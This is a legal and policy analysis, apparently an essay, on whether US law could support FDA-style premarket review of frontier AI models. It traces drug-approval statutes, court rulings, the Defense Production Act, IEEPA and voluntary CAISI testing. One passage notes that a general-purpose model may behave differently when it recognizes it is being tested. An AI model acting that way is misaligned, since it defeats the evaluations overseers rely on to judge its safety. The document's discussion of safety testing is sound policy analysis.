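On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order to put new AI models through a process like drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the American market until the maker has shown that it is safe and works. That power comes from statutes rather than an executive order. Congress built it up through three laws, passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962. When the FDA later tried to extend its authority by regulation, courts stopped it three times.

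Hassett said it was "really quite likely" that any testing would extend to all AI companies, but Insurance Journal (2026) noted that he left unclear whether it would be mandatory. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) reports that he promised companies "a clear road map". Five days later, according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026), he told CNBC that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". The draft order that leaked that month was voluntary, yet President Trump called off the signing on 21 May because he feared it would slow American companies. The version he signed on 2 June cut the draft's review period from 90 days to 30. Its clause against mandatory licensing, which Prairie Public quotes, also covers "preclearance", which is what the FDA does with drugs.

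Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, argues that the FDA comparison failed when Trump canceled the signing, because the FDA does not drop its approval rules when they might inconvenience drug companies. He adds that the draft would have had the National Security Agency test the models in classified evaluations, while civilian agencies would only have helped decide which models the draft covered.

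### 1906: punishment after the sale

In the *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906*, Congress made it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded drugs across state lines. A drug was adulterated if, for example, its strength or purity fell below what the seller claimed. It was misbranded if the label was false or misleading about the drug or its ingredients, or didn't state how much alcohol, morphine, cocaine or certain other substances the drug contained. Sellers didn't have to test a drug, tell the government about it or get permission before selling it.

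Enforcement began only once a drug was on the market. Chemists in the Agriculture Department examined samples. If they found a violation, the department gave the seller a hearing and then passed the case to a federal prosecutor, who had to prove the violation in court. The maximum fine for a first illegal shipment was $200, and a repeat offender risked a $300 fine, a year in prison or both. A court could also order the seizure and destruction of the goods. In 1912 Congress extended the ban to claims about a drug's curative effect, but only if they were "false and fraudulent", so prosecutors had to show that the seller meant to deceive.

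Under this law, a company could sell poison if it labeled the bottle honestly. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* recounts that tests found exactly the ingredients the company had named. Massengill had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs that contained ethanol.

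### 1938: permission by silence

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and that the bill's supporters spent five years fighting to keep its important provisions from being cut. The FDA credits the public outcry over the elixir with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through.

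Section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) barred anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an application for it was in effect. A drug was "new" if experts did not generally recognize it as safe for the use on its label. Drugs already sold under the 1906 act could stay on the market as long as their labels made the same claims.

The section imposed three requirements on drug companies that a government might now impose on AI developers. A company had to report its safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods in full, give the government access to the drug by providing samples on request, and hold the drug back until the application took effect.

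That happened automatically on the 60th day after filing unless the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, intervened. He could postpone the date to as late as the 180th day to study the application. After offering the company a hearing, he could refuse it on any of these grounds:

- the company had not done adequate safety tests
- the tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe
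- the manufacturing methods could not guarantee the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity
- he had too little information to decide whether the drug was safe

So the company had to prove that its drug was safe, but the agency had to find any gaps in the proof before the deadline. If officials did nothing, the company could lawfully sell the drug. A company could appeal a refusal to a federal district court, which had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

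Enforcement also became much easier. A prosecutor had to show only that the company had shipped a new drug without an effective application, and no longer had to show that a label was false or that the drug had hurt anyone. The penalty was up to a year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both, rising to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offense or an intent to defraud. The government could also ask a court to stop the sales, and a court that condemned such a drug had to order its destruction.

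### 1962: nothing without approval

An application for thalidomide, a sedative, which reached the FDA in September 1960, exposed the weakness of a deadline that favored the company. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time the company filed more material. A less persistent reviewer could have let the drug through by missing a deadline. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in countries where it was sold. According to the FDA, news reports in 1962 of how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market aroused public interest in drug regulation.

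With the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, Congress required companies to get an actual approval, so applications no longer took effect automatically if the government did not act. The government had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing on whether it should be approved, and the two sides could agree on more time. If the FDA missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market, and the company's remedy was to ask a court to make the agency decide.

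Congress required proof that a drug worked as well as proof that it was safe. The FDA had to refuse approval without "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which the act defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Testimonials from doctors were not enough. Before testing a drug on people, a company might have to report the results of animal tests, so oversight now began while the product was still in development. After approval, the company had to keep records of patients' experience with the drug and let inspectors copy them, and refusing became an offense. The Secretary could suspend an approval immediately if he found an "imminent hazard" to public health, and he could not delegate that decision.

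Anyone who wants an "FDA for AI" has to choose between the 1938 rule and the 1962 rule, and the choice depends heavily on the agency's size. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, puts CAISI's staff at about 30, Federal News Network reports. Under the 1938 rule, which treats the agency's silence as permission, an office that small would let through models it had not had time to test. It would delay the whole industry under the 1962 rule, which requires approval before release. Hassett's phrase "proven safe" fits the 1962 rule, but developers may not be able to give that kind of proof. A drug company can compare patients who take its drug for a named disease with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Executive Order 14409 follows neither rule, since it leaves the release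 decision to the developer.

### Shortcuts to approval

The FDA has changed this system many times without waiting for Congress. In 1992, under pressure from patients with AIDS who could not wait for long trials, it issued a regulation on accelerated approval. For serious or life-threatening diseases, it would accept evidence that a drug changed a laboratory measurement or some other early sign that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company then had to confirm the benefit in further trials, and if it failed to do so, the FDA could use a faster procedure to withdraw the approval. Drugs still needed approval under section 505, but the agency had changed its view of what evidence was enough. Congress wrote a version of the procedure into the statute in 1997 and broadened it in 2012.

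In 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary created a newer shortcut, "national priority vouchers", which promise very fast reviews for drugs that serve "U.S. national priorities". According to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track drug program*, senior officials were unsure who had the legal authority to sign these approvals. George Tidmarsh, then director of the agency's drug center, declined to sign. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, was to take over but also declined after looking into the legal issues, and the task passed to Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer. These details come from unnamed officials, and the health department says the program puts rigorous scientific review first. The FDA granted the first approval under the program on 9 December 2025 and more in February and March 2026, and it scheduled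 a public hearing for June, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Updates For The Life Sciences Industry Q1 2026*.

The White House has repeatedly announced vouchers alongside drug companies' promises to cut their prices, so Görgen's contrast between an independent FDA and a politically exposed AI review seems overstated. The arrangement also resembles the Clinton administration's use of export licenses to get key recovery into encryption software. Officials who control when a product is released can bargain for things unrelated to its safety.

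### Testing drugs on children

The FDA met more resistance when it asked companies for something new. It approves a drug only for the uses on its label, but doctors may prescribe it for others. In the 1990s they often gave children drugs that companies had tested only on adults. Since children's bodies handle many drugs differently, doctors could not work out a safe dose from a child's weight alone. In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months of market exclusivity if they tested a drug on children at the FDA's request, but the agency could not order the tests.

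The FDA thought the incentive to test drugs on children was too weak. In 1998, after public notice and comment, it issued the Pediatric Rule, which required companies to test every new drug on children unless they qualified for a waiver. A company might have to run these tests even if it had no plans to sell the drug for children, and might also have to develop a version that children could take. If a company refused, the FDA could ask a court for an injunction, fines or a contempt ruling. In rare cases, the FDA could withdraw the drug's approval.

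Two advocacy groups and an association of doctors sued, and Judge Henry Kennedy (2002), in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. FDA*, struck down the rule. The FDA had relied in part on a section of the drug act that lets it make regulations "for the efficient enforcement" of the act. Kennedy held that the section only lets the agency carry out powers that Congress has given it elsewhere. It is not a license to issue any rule that would improve public health. (The Supreme Court had treated the housekeeping statute in *Chrysler* in much the same way.)

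In January 2002, while the case was under way, Congress had renewed the incentives for testing drugs on children and set up ways of paying others to do the tests when companies would not, including a public fund of $200 million for that year. Kennedy concluded from this that Congress had chosen a voluntary system and that a compulsory rule conflicted with it. The FDA lost even though courts at the time still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Kennedy allowed that the rule "may well be a better policy tool than the one enacted by Congress", as CancerNetwork reported, but he was not deciding whether it was wise.

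In the spring of 2002, members of both houses of Congress had already introduced bills to write the pediatric rule into law, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Federal Court Invalidates the FDA Pediatric Rule*. In December the Bush administration announced its support for legislation, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Administration Says It Will Support Legislation to Enforce Pediatric Testing Rule*. Congress made pediatric testing compulsory in 2003.

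Of all the FDA's disputes, the one over the Pediatric Rule is the closest to compulsory AI review. The government starts with voluntary testing, finds that companies do too little of it, and then makes it compulsory. Judge Kennedy struck down the Pediatric Rule because Congress itself had chosen the voluntary system, whereas the voluntary system for AI comes from the President. If Congress passed a law that endorsed only voluntary testing of AI models, an agency that later tried to make the tests compulsory would be in the same position as the FDA was.

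### Tobacco and laboratory tests

Twice the FDA has tried to bring a whole class of product under its control, and both times it lost.

In 1996 the FDA declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and it restricted their sale and advertising to young people. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) that the FDA had no authority to do this. Justice O'Connor reasoned that the drug act does not let the FDA leave a product on the market if it cannot find that the product is safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, so it would have had to ban cigarettes. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965, mostly about labels and advertising, on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA had also told Congress for decades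 that it had no authority over tobacco. O'Connor doubted that Congress would have delegated a decision of such economic and political weight so indirectly, an argument that later developed into the major questions doctrine. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco products in 2009.

The other attempt concerned laboratory-developed tests, which the Congressional Research Service describes as diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. They include many genetic tests for cancer. The FDA had long claimed that these tests were medical devices but had mostly chosen not to enforce its rules against them. Papagiannopoulos writes in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that whether they were devices had been among the most contested questions in food and drug law for decades. In May 2024 the FDA issued a regulation to start treating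 the tests as devices.

Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas threw out the regulation on 31 March 2025. He read the statute's definition of a device as covering physical products that a company makes and sells, and considered a laboratory-developed test to be a service that trained staff perform for a doctor. He also noted that Congress had passed a separate law on laboratories in 1988 and assigned its enforcement to another agency. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FDA's long-standing view carried little weight. The government did not appeal. The ruling removed the regulation nationwide, but it does not bind judges elsewhere because it came from a single district court.

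### Which additions survived?

| Addition | Did the product already need FDA approval? | Effect on companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval, 1992 | Yes | Earlier approval | Congress codified it |
| Tobacco, 1996 | No | New restrictions | Supreme Court rejected it; Congress granted the power in 2009 |
| Pediatric Rule, 1998 | Yes | More tests | District court struck it down; Congress enacted it in 2003 |
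| Laboratory-developed tests, 2024 | The FDA claimed so but rarely enforced it | New review of tests | District court threw it out |
| Priority vouchers, 2025 | Yes | Faster review | First approval in December 2025 |

The FDA's power to add conditions to drug approval is limited, even though Congress created the approval requirement. Drugs had needed the agency's permission for 60 years by the time of the Pediatric Rule, but the FDA still could not add a condition that Congress had left voluntary. The tobacco and laboratory cases, by contrast, are consistent with a rule that the FDA may adjust an approval requirement Congress has created but may not create one for a new product.

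An addition's effect on companies better predicts whether it survived. The additions that survived made approval faster or easier, while those that courts struck down imposed new duties. This is partly because companies don't sue over rules that help them. The survival of accelerated approval is therefore weak evidence that it was lawful before Congress codified it, since the drug companies best placed to challenge it benefited from it.

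Neither version of the pattern supports compulsory AI review, because general-purpose models have no existing approval requirement that an agency could speed up, relax or tighten. As the FDA did with tobacco, an agency would have to claim that an old definition covers a new product and impose a new duty on companies that have strong reasons to sue.

### Could the FDA call a model a medical device?

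The FDA would have to use the definition of a device, which is broad. The 1938 act defined devices as "instruments, apparatus, and contrivances" intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting "the structure or any function of the body". The current version adds machines and implants, among other things. Section 505 covered only drugs, so for decades a company could sell a new device without showing it to the FDA first. Congress created premarket review for devices in 1976, so the FDA's power to hold back a device also comes from a statute.

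Under this definition, whether a model is a device depends on its intended use, which the FDA infers from the maker's labels, advertising and the circumstances of sale. A model sold to hospitals for finding tumors in scans is a device. The same model sold as a general assistant for writing and programming probably is not, even though the company knows that many users will ask about their symptoms. The FDA could try to show a medical purpose from the company's publicity, for instance if the company advertised the model's scores on medical exams and invited users to upload their blood tests, but most of what frontier developers advertise has nothing to do with health.

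The government could try the broader half of the definition, arguing, for example, that a chatbot designed to comfort lonely people affects the function of the brain. In *Brown & Williamson* the Supreme Court left open whether a product can be "intended" to affect the body when its maker makes no medical claims. But novels and films also affect the brain, and a court would be unlikely to accept a reading that made them medical devices. Congress also narrowed the definition in 2016 by removing several kinds of software, including programs for general wellness, hospital administration and some kinds of advice to doctors.

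A hosted model may also be harder to regulate as a device because it resembles a service. Its users get answers but not the model, much as a patient gets a test result but not the laboratory's equipment. In *District Court Strikes Down FDA’s LDT Rule, Opens the Door for Challenges*, Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud (2025) expect the laboratory ruling to encourage challenges wherever the FDA regulates other services as devices. The comparison with laboratories is imperfect, because laboratory staff carry out each test and Congress had given laboratories a law of their own. Congress also implied that some software can be a device when it excluded other software from the definition in 2016. A developer would certainly still argue that its hosted model is a service.

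When a developer sells a model for diagnosis or treatment, the FDA could probably require a report of test results, ask for access to the model as a sample of the product, and, for the riskiest devices, hold back the sale until it approved them. Most medical software goes through a lighter process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

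Even then, the FDA would review whether the model reads scans accurately, not whether it can break into a bank's computers. A model with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview could pass such a review. The FDA has no good basis for demanding a report, access or a hold when a developer sells a general-purpose model as one. If the FDA objected to a medical version, the developer could delete the medical claims and release the same weights as a general assistant the next day.

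## Could the Defense Production Act or emergency powers fill the gap?

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in much broader terms than the drug act. The DPA could probably support a demand for reports on frontier models, but neither statute is a sound basis for stopping a developer from releasing a model to Americans.

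### What section 705 of the DPA allows

The DPA's power to gather information is in section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It entitles the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to:

- obtain information and require reports from any person
- require people to keep records
- inspect their "books, records, and other writings, premises or property"
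- take sworn testimony

The President can use these powers only as needed to enforce or administer the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A developer could therefore argue that the government already had what it needed if CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the model under a voluntary agreement.

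Anyone who willfully refuses a lawful demand risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is negligible for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and section 706 lets it seek an injunction against anyone who is violating the act or about to. A developer that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court. Refusing a demand under the act is much riskier than refusing an executive order with no statute behind it, because prosecutors could name the law the developer had broken.

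Section 705 also bars officials from disclosing information that a company asks to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it faces the same maximum fine and prison term as someone who refuses to provide it.

### The 2023 order and the quarterly reports

President Biden relied on the DPA in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to require "ongoing" reports from companies that were developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until the government had written testing guidance, companies had to report the results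 of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, such as whether a model could help with biological weapons or find software flaws.

The order applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

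The Commerce Department first collected the information by survey. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the DPA to compel developers to report their safety test results, among other things. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS whether it planned to train a model or acquire a cluster above the thresholds within six months. BIS would then send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

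BIS took public comments until 11 October but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the proposal never bound anyone. Three days later Trump told agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new AI policy. Section 705 was unchanged because only Congress can amend it, and a later president could use it to order a similar survey.

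The reporting duty was modest compared with the Trump administration's later program. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that the 2023 order contained only two main categories of regulation for AI and cloud companies, and calls both small by comparison.

### Is a safety report an industrial survey?

Critics of the 2023 order said Biden had turned a law about producing enough goods into one about regulating products. BIS had long used section 705 to survey companies in industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors about what they could make, which suppliers they depended on and whether they could meet military needs in a crisis. A red-team report on whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen does not provide that kind of information.

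BIS argued in its proposal that the military and its suppliers were coming to depend on frontier models. A model that is unreliable, or whose weights a foreign intelligence service can steal, weakens the industrial base. The DPA's definition of "national defense" helps this argument because it includes protecting critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. A report on whether a model can break into a power plant's control systems relates fairly directly to protecting that infrastructure.

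The critics also objected that a survey covers a single point in time, whereas the order demanded reports indefinitely. This objection is weaker, because Section 705 lets the President require reports and record-keeping and doesn't limit how often he can ask. The purpose of the demand is easier to challenge than its frequency. A court would probably accept questions about computing capacity, security and cyber abilities more readily than questions about whether a model gives biased answers, which have little to do with defense production.

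No developer is known to have challenged the survey in court, so no judge decided the question before Trump revoked the order. A new demand limited to capabilities that matter for defense would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. It also could not require companies to act on the results, because section 705 lets the government collect information but not set safety standards.

### Could "inspection" mean testing a model?

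The government's best argument for access rests on the word "property" in section 705. The section lets the President inspect property, and model weights are the developer's property. Because officials cannot learn much about a model by looking at a file of numbers, the argument goes, inspecting it means running and testing it.

A developer would answer that Congress was thinking of visits to offices and factories. The word appears beside books, records and premises, and inspecting those means looking at them where the owner keeps them. To test a model, CAISI might need to run it on thousands of prompts for weeks, possibly on government computers. When Congress wanted products for testing in the 1938 drug act, it required companies to provide samples on request, but section 705 contains no similar requirement.

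Section 705 also lets a company keep its records where they are if it gives the government a certified copy or agrees with the government on what they contain. These alternatives work for an accountant's ledger but not for model weights, because the developer wants to avoid handing over a copy of the weights, and no legal agreement could state what billions of numbers contain.

So the legal case for compelled testing is weak, and Ball and Frazier reached roughly the same conclusion. But officials could get fairly close to it by using the power to demand information. They could subpoena every test result a developer has, question its safety staff under oath, and inspect the records of its experiments at its offices. They might also order the developer to run particular tests and report the results, although it could object that a duty to report information doesn't require it to create any.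 If a developer already tests its models heavily, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, the government might learn most of what it wanted this way, though it would still have to trust the developer's choice of tests.

### Priority orders and the Pentagon's threat

Title I of the DPA is more coercive. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense calls for it. During the pandemic, the government used the DPA to put vaccine-related contracts first.

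A priority order makes a company sell something to the government but doesn't stop it from selling the same thing to others once it has filled the order. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for a new model, the developer would have to serve the Pentagon first but could release the model to the public the same day.

In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the military's terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to drop its limits on using them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to news reports, he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, or he would either invoke the DPA or declare the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and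 the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation.

The threat therefore led to no ruling on whether a priority order can require changes to a product as well as earlier delivery. Commerce's regulations under Title I suggest that requiring changes would be difficult. Unless the department directs otherwise, a seller can reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the seller's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the seller does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were among its regular terms, and that it did not supply a version of Claude without them.

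These exceptions also matter for pre-release review. The government could try to order testing itself by placing a priority order for 30 days' access to an unreleased model. The developer would reply that it doesn't supply unreleased models to anyone. Commerce could then direct it to accept, and a court would have to decide whether the DPA lets the government order a product that is not yet for sale. The government has some chance of winning, because early testing serves national defense and the developer clearly has the model. Developers also give trusted partners early access, and one that sold such access would find it harder to claim that the product was not for sale.

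Title I also lets the President "allocate" materials, services and facilities. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval, so the DPA can keep a product from customers. But the masks were scarce, and exporting them left fewer for American hospitals. The scarcity finding that the DPA requires would be hard to make for a hold on a frontier model, because releasing the model to the public does not leave the military with less of it. The government would want to hold back a dangerous model because it could spread too easily, not because it was in short supply.

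The computing power to run a model can be scarce, so a very large priority order for it might delay a launch as a side effect. A judge would probably ask why the military needed so much of one company's capacity in the week of the launch.

The DPA also does not let the government take a model outright. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that one title of the original act let the President requisition property, but that Congress did not renew it in 1953. Congress later repealed that title, according to a note in the official compilation of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950). A president therefore could not use its requisition procedure, which Truman avoided, to seize model weights today.

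### How long the DPA will last

Like the old export-control statute, the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap spending act that Trump signed on 2 September extended the DPA again, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December 2026. Trump used the DPA again on 22 October to allow federal funding of oil projects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

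A lapse might not end the power to collect information immediately. Section 705 applies while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", and the government could cite those words to keep collecting reports. A developer would point out that the expiry clause also covers section 705, and that officials can use section 705 only to enforce or administer the act, which would leave them little to administer once most of it had expired. The question is untested. Either way, a reporting program that Congress can interrupt every few months would be a poor basis for permanent review.

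Congress may also make Title I harder to use. H.R. 7688, a bill to extend the DPA until September 2031, would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A president could not order priority access to a model merely because he thought it useful for defense. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

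### What IEEPA requires

A president who declares an emergency can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which kept export controls in force during the long periods when their own statute had lapsed. IEEPA requires a threat from abroad, which the president could easily show, for example by citing Chinese hackers who use American models to attack the power grid.

The other condition is much harder to meet. IEEPA covers transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A company in Toronto that buys access to a model has such an interest, but a sale to a company in Ohio normally involves no foreign interest. The government could argue that foreign funds have an interest in the models of several American AI developers because they own shares in those companies. This argument is risky because shareholders do not ordinarily own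 a company's assets, and because accepting it would bring a large part of the American economy under a law about foreign transactions.

Harvard Law Review's essay on the June letter argues that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis overall than export control. The Treasury Department, which runs sanctions under IEEPA, has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and IEEPA, unlike the export statute, has an exemption for information. But the essay notes that Treasury already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia. That is a closer precedent for cutting off a hosted model than anything in the export rules, because sanctions can cover a service and the government does not have to show that an item left the country.

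The essay also considers Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed under IEEPA in May 2019, declaring an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Department block dealings in technology designed, made or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. It might use the same power to keep a Chinese AI model off the American market before release. But because the order concerns technology coming from abroad, Commerce could not readily use it against a model that Anthropic built in San Francisco.

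### TikTok, WeChat and the exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The statute's examples include books, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. The exemption does not cover certain material already under export control.

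The exemption defeated Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In August 2020 he issued orders under IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, relying on the emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873. In September the Commerce Department listed the transactions it would prohibit, which would have removed both apps from American app stores and later cut TikTok off from the hosting and network services it needed to run.

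TikTok sued in Washington, and on 27 September Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not the videos. Nichols replied that the statute also forbids indirect regulation, and that the purpose and effect of the ban were to stop Americans from sharing videos and other content across borders. Three TikTok creators also sued in Pennsylvania, where Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the remaining restrictions because the creators' videos were informational materials. Nichols then blocked the same restrictions on 7 December, partly because Commerce had not properly considered less drastic alternatives.

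Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on 19 September on a different ground, because the app's users had raised serious First Amendment questions. All these rulings were preliminary, and President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 before an appeals court had decided how far the exemption goes. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that targeted TikTok by name, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

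The exemption may cover AI, because a hosted model sends its users text and images, which closely resemble the items on the statute's list. A customer of Anthropic made this argument in a lawsuit over the June letter. The government would reply that Treasury reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists when the transaction takes place. That reading would cover a finished film but not a chatbot's answer, which does not exist until a user asks for it. The government's argument is reasonable, but judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and TikTok's users were also posting videos that did not exist when Commerce announced its ban.

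Open weights may have the stronger claim to the exemption, because they are finished before the developer posts them and everyone receives the same file. The government would argue that weights are a tool and not information in the sense Congress meant, since people use them to make a computer do something. Phonograph records and CD-ROMs also need a machine, but most carry something for a person to hear or read. No court has decided whether model weights are closer to a recording or to a machine part.

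### The tariff decision

The Supreme Court's most important ruling on IEEPA in decades was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the statute to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

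The Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs. The government had relied on his power to "regulate" importation, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that those two words, which are 16 words apart in the statute, "cannot bear such weight". IEEPA lists the President's powers using nine verbs, including "investigate", "compel" and "prohibit", and the list does not mention tariffs or duties. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses such words and usually limits the rate or duration. The government could not name another statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. Because IEEPA treats imports and exports alike, the government's reading would also have let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

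Six justices agreed on that much, but only three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Those three rejected the government's claim that the doctrine does not apply to emergency statutes, and they saw no reason to suspend it for tariffs just because tariffs affect foreign affairs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough, so there is no majority for applying the doctrine to IEEPA.

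The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant. IEEPA does not list tariffs among the President's powers, but it does let the President "prevent or prohibit" exports and other foreign transactions. An order to stop serving a model to customers abroad would therefore have a stronger basis in the text than the tariffs did. But the Supreme Court described the statute's nine verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description fits a developer selling to customers in Toronto, but it is hard to extend to one launching a model in Ohio.

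The decision is worse for compulsory testing. None of IEEPA's verbs clearly covers making a company submit a product to the government before release. "Investigate" comes closest, and the government could combine it with "compel". But the Court counted it against Trump that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in roughly fifty years, and no president has used it to examine a company's unreleased product for the domestic market either.

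### What IEEPA could support

IEEPA expressly lets the President demand records and reports about the transactions it covers. Biden used this power in another part of the 2023 order, which told Commerce to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help hackers. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. A future president could also ask developers which foreign customers use a model and what they do with it. A demand for safety test results would be harder to justify under IEEPA unless the government tied it to a particular foreign transaction. The DPA is the better statute for demanding those results.

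The government's best way to get access to a model would be through a license requirement. IEEPA lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so he could prohibit a developer from serving foreign customers without a license and grant one only after CAISI had tested the model. This would work much like a license condition under the export rules, but would avoid the question of whether using a model is an export. However, the developer could raise IEEPA's exemption for information, and the TikTok rulings give it a good chance of winning at least an early injunction.

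The same order could delay a model's launch abroad. A company that earns much of its revenue from foreign customers might accept testing at home as well to avoid that delay. If the company released the model only to Americans in the United States and refused the test, the government would have to point to the company's foreign shareholders to argue that IEEPA applied.

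## How voluntary is voluntary review?

The government can get by agreement much of what these statutes may not let it demand. Five large developers let CAISI examine their models, and no law punishes a developer that declines. But officials control export licenses and federal contracts, and can use them to hurt the business of a developer that refuses. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request in June 2026, only two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

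### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do without them. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST's announcement covers access and information-sharing but mentions no right to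 delay a release.

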